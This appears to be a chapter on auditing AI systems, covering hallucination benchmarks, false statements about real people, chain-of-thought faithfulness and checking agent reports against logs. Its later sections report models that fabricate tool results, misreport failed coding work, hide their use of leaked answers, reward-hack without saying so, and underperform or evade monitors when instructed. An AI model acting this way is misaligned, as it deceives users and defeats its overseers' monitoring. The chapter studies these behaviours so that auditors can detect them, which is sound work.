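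Deleting everything related to a secret would prevent such inferences but could make the assistant useless. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, therefore also checked whether memory systems kept what the user had not asked them to forget, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the system had first stored it. They made 135 requests to each of six systems. No system fully met more than two of them (1.5%), and most systems met none.

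Someone who steals an assistant's stored files can learn more than someone who can only ask it questions. Ameur and colleagues searched the files after an ordinary deletion and recovered 70 of 71 secrets. They then encrypted each memory with a key that depended on everything the model had seen when writing it. Destroying the key to one message therefore made every memory written with that message in view unreadable, including copies in backups. This left no recoverable secrets, but it also destroyed unrelated memories. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the assistant's memories when it summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The method can't remove a secret that a user repeated in another message, or one that the assistant had already sent to someone else.

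## Answers that depart from their source or from the facts

The tests described so far measure what a system reveals about people. Tests for integrity failures measure whether its answers are reliable. This can mean that an answer is faithful, agreeing with what it is meant to report, such as a document, or that it is factual, agreeing with the world. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be unfaithful, but detecting that takes other tests.

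Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article about a drug trial. The trial had 400 patients, but the article wrongly gives the number as 500. The summary could contain any of these sentences:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it | "The trial lasted 12 weeks." | "The trial had 500 patients." |
| The article does not support it | "The drug is also on sale in Canada." | "Hospital admissions fell by 30%." |

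A summary that repeats the figure of 500 is faithful to the article, even though the figure is wrong. The article needs correcting, but the model did what the user asked. The sentence about Canada is true, but the article doesn't mention Canada. An auditor who checked the summary only against the facts would pass that sentence, although it misleads a user who wants to know what the article contains. A model that adds information from memory will also sometimes get it wrong.

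A model can be good at keeping to a supplied document but poor at recalling facts, or the reverse. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on a set of Google benchmarks that measure both. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the document in 70% of its responses but answered only 31% of difficult factual questions correctly from memory. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 36% and 57%.

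In aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues average seven tests into a single hallucination score. Some of the tests measure factual recall, and others measure whether text is faithful to a source. A model with good recall and unfaithful summaries could therefore get the same score as one with poor recall and faithful summaries.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A typical faithfulness test has three steps:

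1. Split the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own. "The 12-week trial enrolled 400 patients in Leeds" contains three: the length, the number of patients and the place.
2. Compare each claim with the source. An entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, can label the claim as supported, contradicted or neither. A judge model, which is a general language model with instructions for the task, can do the same.
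3. Combine the results, either as the share of claims that the source doesn't support or as the share of answers that contain at least one such claim.

The splitting can itself introduce errors. If the answer says "The company claims that the drug is safe" and the software shortens this to "The drug is safe", a faithful report becomes an unsupported claim. The software also has to replace words like "she" and "it" with names, or the entailment model can't identify what the claim is about.

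The two ways of combining the results give very different numbers. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The share of eight-claim summaries with at least one unsupported claim is then

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

With 20 claims per summary, 33% of summaries would contain an error. A model can therefore lower its error rate per answer just by writing shorter answers. Errors probably cluster in the harder documents, though, and then fewer than 15% of the summaries would contain one. An auditor should report the error rates per claim and per answer, along with the average number of claims.

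### What a judge's mistakes do to the error rate

Judges make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, false alarms can inflate the error rate. The rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 3% of the supported claims. It reports

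0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.5%

This is more than twice the true rate. A model that made no errors would have a reported rate of 3%. A model with a true rate of 4% would have a reported rate of 6.1%, so doubling the true rate raises the reported rate by only about a third.

An auditor who knows the judge's two rates can rearrange the formula to correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

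The correction depends heavily on the false positive rate. For the same reported rate, the estimated share of unsupported claims falls to 0.7% if the judge flags 4% of supported claims instead of 3%, and rises to 3.3% if it flags 2%. To measure a false positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs about 1,100 claims that people have confirmed as supported. The judge's rates can also change with the subject and with the model that wrote the answers, so figures from one audit may not apply to another.

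### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Several judge models then assess each response as a whole rather than claim by claim, and one unsupported claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025).

A model could do well on such a test by saying almost nothing, so the judges also reject responses that don't properly address the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". This reply counts as inaccurate because it is useless to the user, even though it is faithful to the source.

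In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the second version of the benchmark with 74%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 69–70%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62% and GPT-5.1 scored 50%. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had scored 83.6% on the first version. Google kept the same prompts for the second version but replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and changed the judges' instructions, so the lower scores don't show that models became less faithful.

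Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall that they report imply the following counts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses that the judge caught | 33 of 68 (49%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |
| Supported responses that the judge wrongly failed | 42 of 252 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

These error rates are high. The judges agreed with the human raters 76% and 72% of the time, while a judge that passed every response would have agreed 79% of the time. Because such a judge would have caught no failures, Cheng and colleagues were right not to choose judges by overall agreement.

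A benchmark score is the average of the two judges' verdicts. If the judges made mistakes at these rates on every model, a model whose responses were all supported would score only about 78%, so the leader's 74% could be close to perfect. But a model whose responses were all unsupported would score about 42%, and o3 scored below that, at 36%. Rejected responses may explain some of the gap. If they don't explain all of it, the judges' error rates must differ between models, and correcting the scores would take a separate set of human ratings for each model. The published margins of about two points are the size expected from sampling error alone, so they don't account for the judges' errors.

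Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google made the benchmark and a Google model scores highest on it. Language models tend to favour their own outputs, so Cheng and colleagues use judge models from both Google and OpenAI. These two companies' models may still have an advantage over other companies' models.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that tests models on summarising articles. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals. A model must summarise each one using only the information in it, and Vectara's own detector gives the summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

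Vectara launched this version shortly after Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These rates are per summary. If a summary has eight claims and the detector makes no mistakes, a rate of 10% means that about 1.3% of claims are unsupported.

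It is surprising that such a small model did best. More capable models may add their own inferences, which the prompt forbids, or the detector might penalise summaries that reword the article more freely. Human ratings would help to decide between these explanations, but Vectara's announcement gives no error rates for the detector. The company's own researchers, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that limitations in current hallucination detection prompted their further work on measuring faithfulness.

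The leaderboard also leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. If a model would hallucinate on 10% of the articles but refuses to summarise half of that 10%, its rate falls to 5.3%. Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised and limits its main chart to models that summarised at least 95%, but this model would still qualify because it summarised exactly 95%.

Some newer tests check faithfulness as part of a realistic task. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test in which agents produce legal documents and three judges mark each document against a list of requirements. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement. This is closer to how a law firm would treat the document, but the combined score doesn't show how often hallucination caused a failure.

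### Scoring a model that can decline to answer

On factual questions, a model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. Suppose two models each get the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Declined | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong | 25 | 40 |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 87.5% | 20% |

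Model A has higher accuracy, a measure that counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad. Model B does better on the other two measures. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, Model A scores 60 − 35k and Model B scores 50 − 10k. Model A scores higher only if k is below 0.4, so a user who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good is better off with Model B.

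The last measure in the table can mislead when a model answers most questions correctly. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones gets the worst possible result, 100%, because it never declined to answer. A model with 10 right, 20 wrong and 70 declined gets 22%, although it gave four times as many wrong answers. An auditor should also report wrong answers as a share of all questions.

### AA-Omniscience

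Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that uses all three measures. It asks difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined, and the main measures are

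net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

A model can lead on net score without being good at avoiding false answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it ranked first on both net score and accuracy but only 15th on avoiding false answers. It answered so many questions correctly that it kept the top net score despite guessing on many of the others.

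Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, with 3,000 questions and without those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the newest standings with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third on this measure, which suggests that a model can do well on it by often declining to answer.

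The top net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though the new questions are harder. Most of the gain seems to come from models knowing more. Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36%, which with its net score implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled that accuracy, but its hallucination rate is no lower. The Gemini 4 results show that developers can also get a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

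Models show little sign of having trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The grader seems to matter less here than in FACTS Grounding, presumably because it only has to compare a short answer with a reference. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point when it moved its checks to a newer grading model in August.

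A more serious limitation is that the benchmark tells models to answer only if confident. Most users don't give this instruction, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than on the benchmark. An auditor could run the questions with and without the instruction.

### Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks are partly to blame for false answers. Their argument can be set out as follows:

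1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. Under that scoring, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.
3. Developers train and select models to score well on these benchmarks.
4. Therefore, developers end up with models that guess when they are uncertain.

The first premise has good support, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way. The second is simple arithmetic, since even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, which is better than zero. The pattern also appears in practice. On the FACTS questions that models answer from memory, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but it declined only 2% of the questions. GPT-5 declined 13% and was right more often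 when it did answer (64% against 58%).

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the prompt and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score. A target of 75% gives a penalty of three points, and 90% gives nine. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens of benchmarks that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards this. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index, with accuracy counting for 10% and avoiding false answers for 5%.

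The third premise is weaker. Kalai and colleagues prove which behaviour earns the highest score, but they don't test whether changing the scoring makes developers produce models that guess less. Developers who face the same benchmarks have also produced models that guess at very different rates. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Benchmark scoring may push all developers towards models that guess, but developers' other choices clearly also strongly affect how often their models do so.

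*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the scoring rewards guessing but lists other causes of overconfidence. Fine-tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, and training on human preferences can reward answers that sound confident whether or not they are right. If so, better scoring would solve only part of the problem.

A penalty could also make models decline too much. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the FACTS questions, and only half of the answers it gave were right. It was evidently poor at recognising which answers it knew. Kalai and colleagues would also count this as a failure, since they want models to answer whenever their confidence exceeds the stated target. They suggest auditing this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets.

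They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. Under this scheme, a wrong boiling point counts the same as a false accusation of murder.

### False statements about real people

A false statement about a real person can be both an integrity failure and a privacy problem, and it can harm someone who never used the system.

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation.

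An auditor can easily look for such inventions by asking the same question several times, because conflicting answers can't all be true. But Staufer and Morehouse found that consistent answers can still be false. The auditor therefore needs the facts from a reliable source, and for private people that usually means asking them.

OpenAI's in-house test PersonQA asks models questions about people using publicly available facts. OpenAI reported in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that o3 answered correctly more often than the earlier o1 (59% against 47%) but also hallucinated twice as often (33% against 16%). Accuracy alone would have made o3 look safer to ask about people. These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Models also learn facts about people with a public profile more easily than facts about private individuals, who have fewer ways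 to correct a false story.

To test what models say about someone less famous, Monperrus asked 29 of them for his own biography, in queries made up to February 2026. Several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors, while GPT-5.1 got two facts wrong. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts that this is true but considers it a different kind of failure, because the model gave no biography. For a private person, such a reply may be the best possible answer. The test is only one example, but anyone can repeat it with their own name and will know which answers are false.

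### The Norwegian complaint and the duty of accuracy

In March 2025, the privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had produced a false account of a Norwegian man murdering two of his children and going to prison for it. The output included his full name and details that resembled his real life. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's October 2026 analysis, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

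The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires an organisation that processes personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation must also take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

Jansen argues that the first and harder question is whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. On this view, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime novel with a named neighbour as the killer, readers will not normally take the result as information about the neighbour. The Norwegian output mixed the invented crime with details close to the man's real life, so it is much harder to dismiss as fiction.

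A false statement about a person should still count as personal data. A credit agency that wrongly records a woman as bankrupt holds inaccurate personal data about her, and the duty of accuracy exists for such cases. If only true statements could be personal data, the duty would cover little more than information that had gone out of date.

It is less clear what correction would involve. The credit agency can change one entry in a database, but a developer may find no entry to change, and the model might never produce the accusation again. A filter that blocks the man's name would stop the accusation, but it would also block true statements about him and leave the model unchanged. The regulator may have to decide which of these measures are reasonable steps.

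An auditor can test whether a correction worked by asking the original question in many forms. If none of 300 independent replies contains the accusation, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 1% of replies to such questions. A rate just below 1% may still be too high if the chatbot is popular and the accusation is murder.

### Why less memorisation may not mean less invention

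Memorisation tests would probably not have predicted the Norwegian output. The murders never happened, so an extraction test would have had no training record of them to find. Removing records about the man might have taken away the real details that made the story believable, but it would not have trained the model to decline questions about him.

Reducing memorisation can make a model fabricate more, as seems to have happened with the differentially private models that Ramesh and colleagues tested. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can get it right reliably only by memorising it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never make a false statement if it only repeated error-free training text or always replied "I don't know". Real models instead learn general patterns, such as what a birthday looks like, and can produce a plausible date for anyone.

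Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts with no pattern, a model's error rate right after pre-training should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, as they tend to after pre-training. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to decline to answer.

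Suppose a model gives the right phone number for 300 of 1,000 people, gives a wrong number for 200 and declines to answer for the other 500. The developer removes all 1,000 records and retrains the model. If it still answers as often as before, it gives about 500 wrong numbers. An extraction test would show no leak, but the number of false answers has more than doubled. Some of the new numbers may belong to other people, who could get calls meant for someone else, as Fernando did.

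Reducing memorisation does help with one kind of false statement, where a model repeats a false story about someone that it memorised from its training data. Removing that story addresses the cause. If the developer allows it, an auditor can search the training data for the claim to tell whether the model memorised it or invented it.

Developers who remove personal data therefore also need to train the model to decline questions about the people concerned. To check whether that worked, an auditor should ask about the same people before and after the change, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If right answers fall, the model is revealing less, but the auditor needs the count of wrong answers to tell whether it has started making things up instead.

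## False accounts of the model's own reasoning and actions

A model can also make false statements about itself. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and agents usually end a task with a report of what they did. Stated reasoning is unfaithful if it omits something that drove the answer, and a report is fabricated if it describes work the model did not do.

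Suppose an agent fixes a bug and reports that all the tests pass, although three of them fail. If it never ran the tests, it fabricated the result. If it ran them but confused the latest output with an earlier one, it made an ordinary error. The report is a lie only if the model represents the truth (here, that three tests fail) and states something else. A fabricated report can be a lie, but a model can also make up a test result the way it makes up a person's birthday, by producing the kind of text that usually appears at that point.

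Comparing an agent's report with a record of the run can show that the report is false, but not whether the model lied. An auditor can try to test for lying with a benchmark called MASK, which first gets the model's answer to a question without pressure, then pushes it towards a different answer and measures how often it contradicts its first one. Anthropic used MASK for its 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 contradicted itself less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but more often than Opus 4.8. Some of these contradictions may not be lies, because the pressure could have changed what the model represents as true.

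### The hint test

An auditor usually doesn't know what drove an answer. The standard test of stated reasoning therefore plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions again, each with a hint towards an option the model did not choose, such as "The answer key says C".
3. Count the answers that move to the hinted option.
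4. Read the reasoning behind those answers and count how many acknowledge the hint.

acknowledgement rate = moved answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all moved answers

If 200 of 1,000 answers change to the hinted option and the hint appears in the reasoning for 50 of those 200, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

Some of those answers would have changed anyway because of random sampling. The auditor can estimate how many by asking the questions again without a hint. If 40 answers change to the same options by chance, the hint caused only about 160 of the 200 changes. If none of the 40 mention the hint, the corrected rate is 50/160, or about 31%.

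That correction depends on an assumption about how often the 40 answers that moved by chance mention the hint. If they mention it as often as the others do, they account for 10 of the 50 mentions, and the rate stays at 25%. If all 40 mention it, only 10 of the 160 answers that the hint drove acknowledge it, which is 6%. The auditor can't tell which answers moved by chance, so the report should state the assumption.

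The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint. A model might write "The answer key says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrive at C. If 20 of the 50 mentions are like this, a rule that requires the model to admit relying on the hint lowers the rate from 25% to 15%. A judge model often applies the rule, and its errors distort the rate as they do when it compares summaries with documents. The result also depends on whether the auditor checks the reasoning or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the two diverge in open models. An acknowledgment that appears only in the reasoning does not help a user who sees only the answer.

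### What the tests have found

In 2023, Turpin and others showed that language models could write reasoning to justify answers they had actually derived from superficial cues in the prompt, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). One might expect models since trained to reason at length before answering to disclose more about how they reach their answers.

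Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledge in their reasoning the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). That model is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the result does show that training a model to reason at length is not enough to make it disclose what influenced it.

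Later work suggests that an average acknowledgment rate can hide large differences between types of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who used equal numbers of each would report an average of about 48%, which is far from both rates. Unacknowledged helpful hints are also easy to overlook, because people have less reason to question a correct answer.

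The choice of hint may explain why studies disagree. According to *Lie to Me*, another team found that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that team used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with the user's opinion. An auditor should report a separate rate for each kind of hint, along with how often the hint changed the answer, because a rate based on only five changed answers is very weak evidence.

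Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on ordinary benchmark questions, for example by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two questions when that would be a contradiction. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is the Elbe longer than the Seine?" and "Is the Seine longer than the Elbe?", with a different plausible argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and a tendency to answer yes may have led to both. Random sampling can also produce such a pair, so the auditor has to look for a pattern over many pairs and repeated runs. The paper found that models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

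### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Critics argue that the hint test makes written reasoning look less useful than it is. Von Arx, Deng and others at METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that a chain of thought "may be highly informative" despite results like these.

One reason to agree is that a hint that names option C needs no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything about it. If the hint were instead a set of equations whose solution gave the right option, the model would probably have to solve them in writing, where a reader could see it. Serious misconduct by an agent is more like the equations because it often takes several steps.

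A model's reasoning can be useful evidence of cheating, even if it often omits other influences. Naru News reports that OpenAI researchers tried in 2025 to catch a model that cheated on programming tasks by ending the tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

Another objection, which *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), is that such tests only compare outputs. A hint test can show that the hint changed the answer and that the reasoning did not mention it, but not what happened inside the model.

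These objections limit what the test proves, but the reasoning still doesn't explain the model's choice well. Suppose a model would choose B without a hint, but when given a hint toward C, it chooses C and writes a page of chemistry to support it, without mentioning the hint. A reader who takes the page as the model's grounds for choosing C is mistaken, even if every sentence about chemistry is true. Leaving out the hint therefore makes the reasoning an unfaithful account of the choice. It doesn't show that the model lied, because the model may not represent the hint's effect at all.

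Researchers use a separate term, monitorability, for how well someone can detect what matters about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. Conversely, the cheating model's reasoning was useful to the monitor, but the same model might fail a hint test. Auditors should therefore not infer one property from the other.

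### Testing whether the written steps matter

An auditor can also change the model's reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and others cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the final answers changed. If a model gives the same answer when it is given only the first line of its reasoning, the rest probably did not affect the answer. The results depended on both the task and the model, so a model that relies on its written steps in arithmetic may not do so in law.

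An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the auditor has inserted a mistake into the written reasoning. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing that down. In the second case, the model did use the reasoning, but the written version is incomplete.

With white-box access, an auditor can look for influences on a model that its written reasoning omits. For its Mythos 5 card, Anthropic looked for "grader awareness", meaning internal signs that the model was considering that another program would score its work. It used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In training tasks where the grading was easy to exploit, this tool detected grader awareness far more often than a monitor that read only the written reasoning.

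When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness, the model less often did things that graders tend to reward, such as announcing that it was following the user's instructions. This is better evidence than a gap between two detectors because it shows that the activity affected the output, though mostly its presentation. The gap between the detectors probably overstates what the reasoning left out, because the monitor looked only for references to guidelines that did not exist, which is a narrower sign of grader awareness.

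### Checking reports against logs

Reports of actions are easier to verify than reasoning, because the software that runs an agent can record what the agent does. A thorough check works in both directions:

1. Record every command, its output and every changed file in a log that the agent can't edit.
2. Split the agent's report into claims such as "I ran the tests" and "all 48 passed".
3. Look for the event in the log that supports each claim.
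4. List the important failures in the log, such as failed tests and missing features, and check whether the report mentions them.

Suppose a report makes ten claims and the log supports nine of them. The log also contains four failures, of which the report mentions one. Only 10% of the claims are unsupported, but the report omits 75% of the failures. An auditor who checked only the claims would miss these omissions.

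The auditor also has to read the log from the beginning. If three of 48 tests failed and the agent deleted them, the last entry would show 45 tests, all passing. The agent's claim that all tests pass would match that entry but still mislead the user. The auditor can't fully check some claims. For example, a log can show that the agent opened a contract, but not that it "reviewed the contract carefully".

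Some disclosures are also hard to mark as honest or dishonest. Anthropic gave models a script that counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called this a "convention". It told the user that the zeros lowered the averages, but someone who skimmed the reply could easily miss that using them was a mistake.

### Invented tool results and missing attachments

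The simplest test of fabricated work doesn't require a log. The auditor asks a model to run a command or read a file but gives it no tool to do so, so any result it reports is invented. Anthropic used 500 of these prompts and another 500 that referred to something missing, such as a file the user had not attached. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model made something up instead of pointing out the problem.

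| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |

With 500 prompts, chance could easily explain the gap between 13% and 15%, but not the gap between 18% and 6%. Anthropic connects the result to Mythos 5's tendency to attempt factual questions instead of declining them.

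The figures are not rates for ordinary use. Anthropic built the unavailable-tool set from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had made up a result, and warns that this puts that model at a disadvantage. The effect can be large. If a model invents a result on 500 of 10,000 prompts and the tester keeps only those 500, the failure rate on its original answers rises from 5% to 100%. The model might do better on a second try, but comparing it with other models would still be unfair.

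### Summaries of failed coding work

Anthropic also tests whether models disclose failures in coding work without being asked. It takes transcripts from earlier training runs in which the work clearly went wrong and gives them to the model under test as if they were its own. It then asks for a summary or a description of the change, sometimes adding "Looks like you did a great job!" A response counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

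According to Digital Applied (2026), the card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The card describes the result as slightly worse than Opus 4.8's but much better than that of any other Claude model tested.

A difference this large is good evidence of improvement, but neither figure estimates how often a model misleads programmers in practice. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had gone on to mislead the user. The transcripts were also shorter than similar cases in real use, and the models being tested had not done the work themselves. Anthropic expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use, which is a weaker claim than expecting the rates to carry over.

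The test also treats it as dishonest both to leave out a failed test and to write that it passed. An auditor would want to separate these failures, because a user can discover an omission by asking whether anything went wrong, but a user who reads a false claim may see no need to ask.

### How the wording of the question affects honesty

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the result can depend on what the auditor asks. Models had to solve problems using the company's internal data, in an environment where they could easily come across leaked answers. In some cases, the instructions forbade them to use the tools that would reveal the leaks. Anthropic then counted separately how often a model that had seen a leak:

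- referred to the leaked information in its answer
- volunteered that it had seen the leak
- reasoned about hiding this from the user
- admitted it when asked directly.

When asked, Claude models admitted using leaked information in the vast majority of cases. But even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so about 25% of the time. All the Claude models became less likely to mention using leaked information when the instructions described this as "cheating". An auditor who only asked direct questions would therefore conclude that the models were almost always honest, while a user who didn't know to ask might never learn about the leak.

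Anthropic rarely found models reasoning about hiding a leak, and the examples it found were fairly harmless. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate concealment, but the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may omit an intention to hide a leak.

### When training removes the evidence

Training can make this omission more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model.

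Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), records three changes over the course of training. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

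An auditor who counted only the words about hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did. Silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The number of words about hacking fell by a much larger proportion, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

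In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The result also fits earlier OpenAI research. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning in 2025, the model still cheated, though less, and stopped mentioning it.

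Auditors have to measure how often a behaviour occurs using evidence other than the model's account of it. Google could detect hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention because they left signs in the solutions. With such evidence, an auditor can calculate what share of the detected hacks the reasoning mentions. This can still underestimate how many hacks go unmentioned, because it misses any that show up in neither the solution nor the reasoning.

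The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. It also says that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra evades monitoring in ordinary use.

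Astra may well behave better than its predecessor, but flags alone can't show by how much if the monitor relies on written reasoning. Suppose the older model commits 100 violations and the monitor catches 90 of them. If the monitor catches only 60% of the newer model's violations, 45 flags would correspond to 75 violations. Flags would have halved, but violations would have fallen by only a quarter. As with judge models, an auditor would have to measure the monitor's true positive rate separately for each model, here using violations confirmed from the logs.

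## How these audits differ from general safety testing

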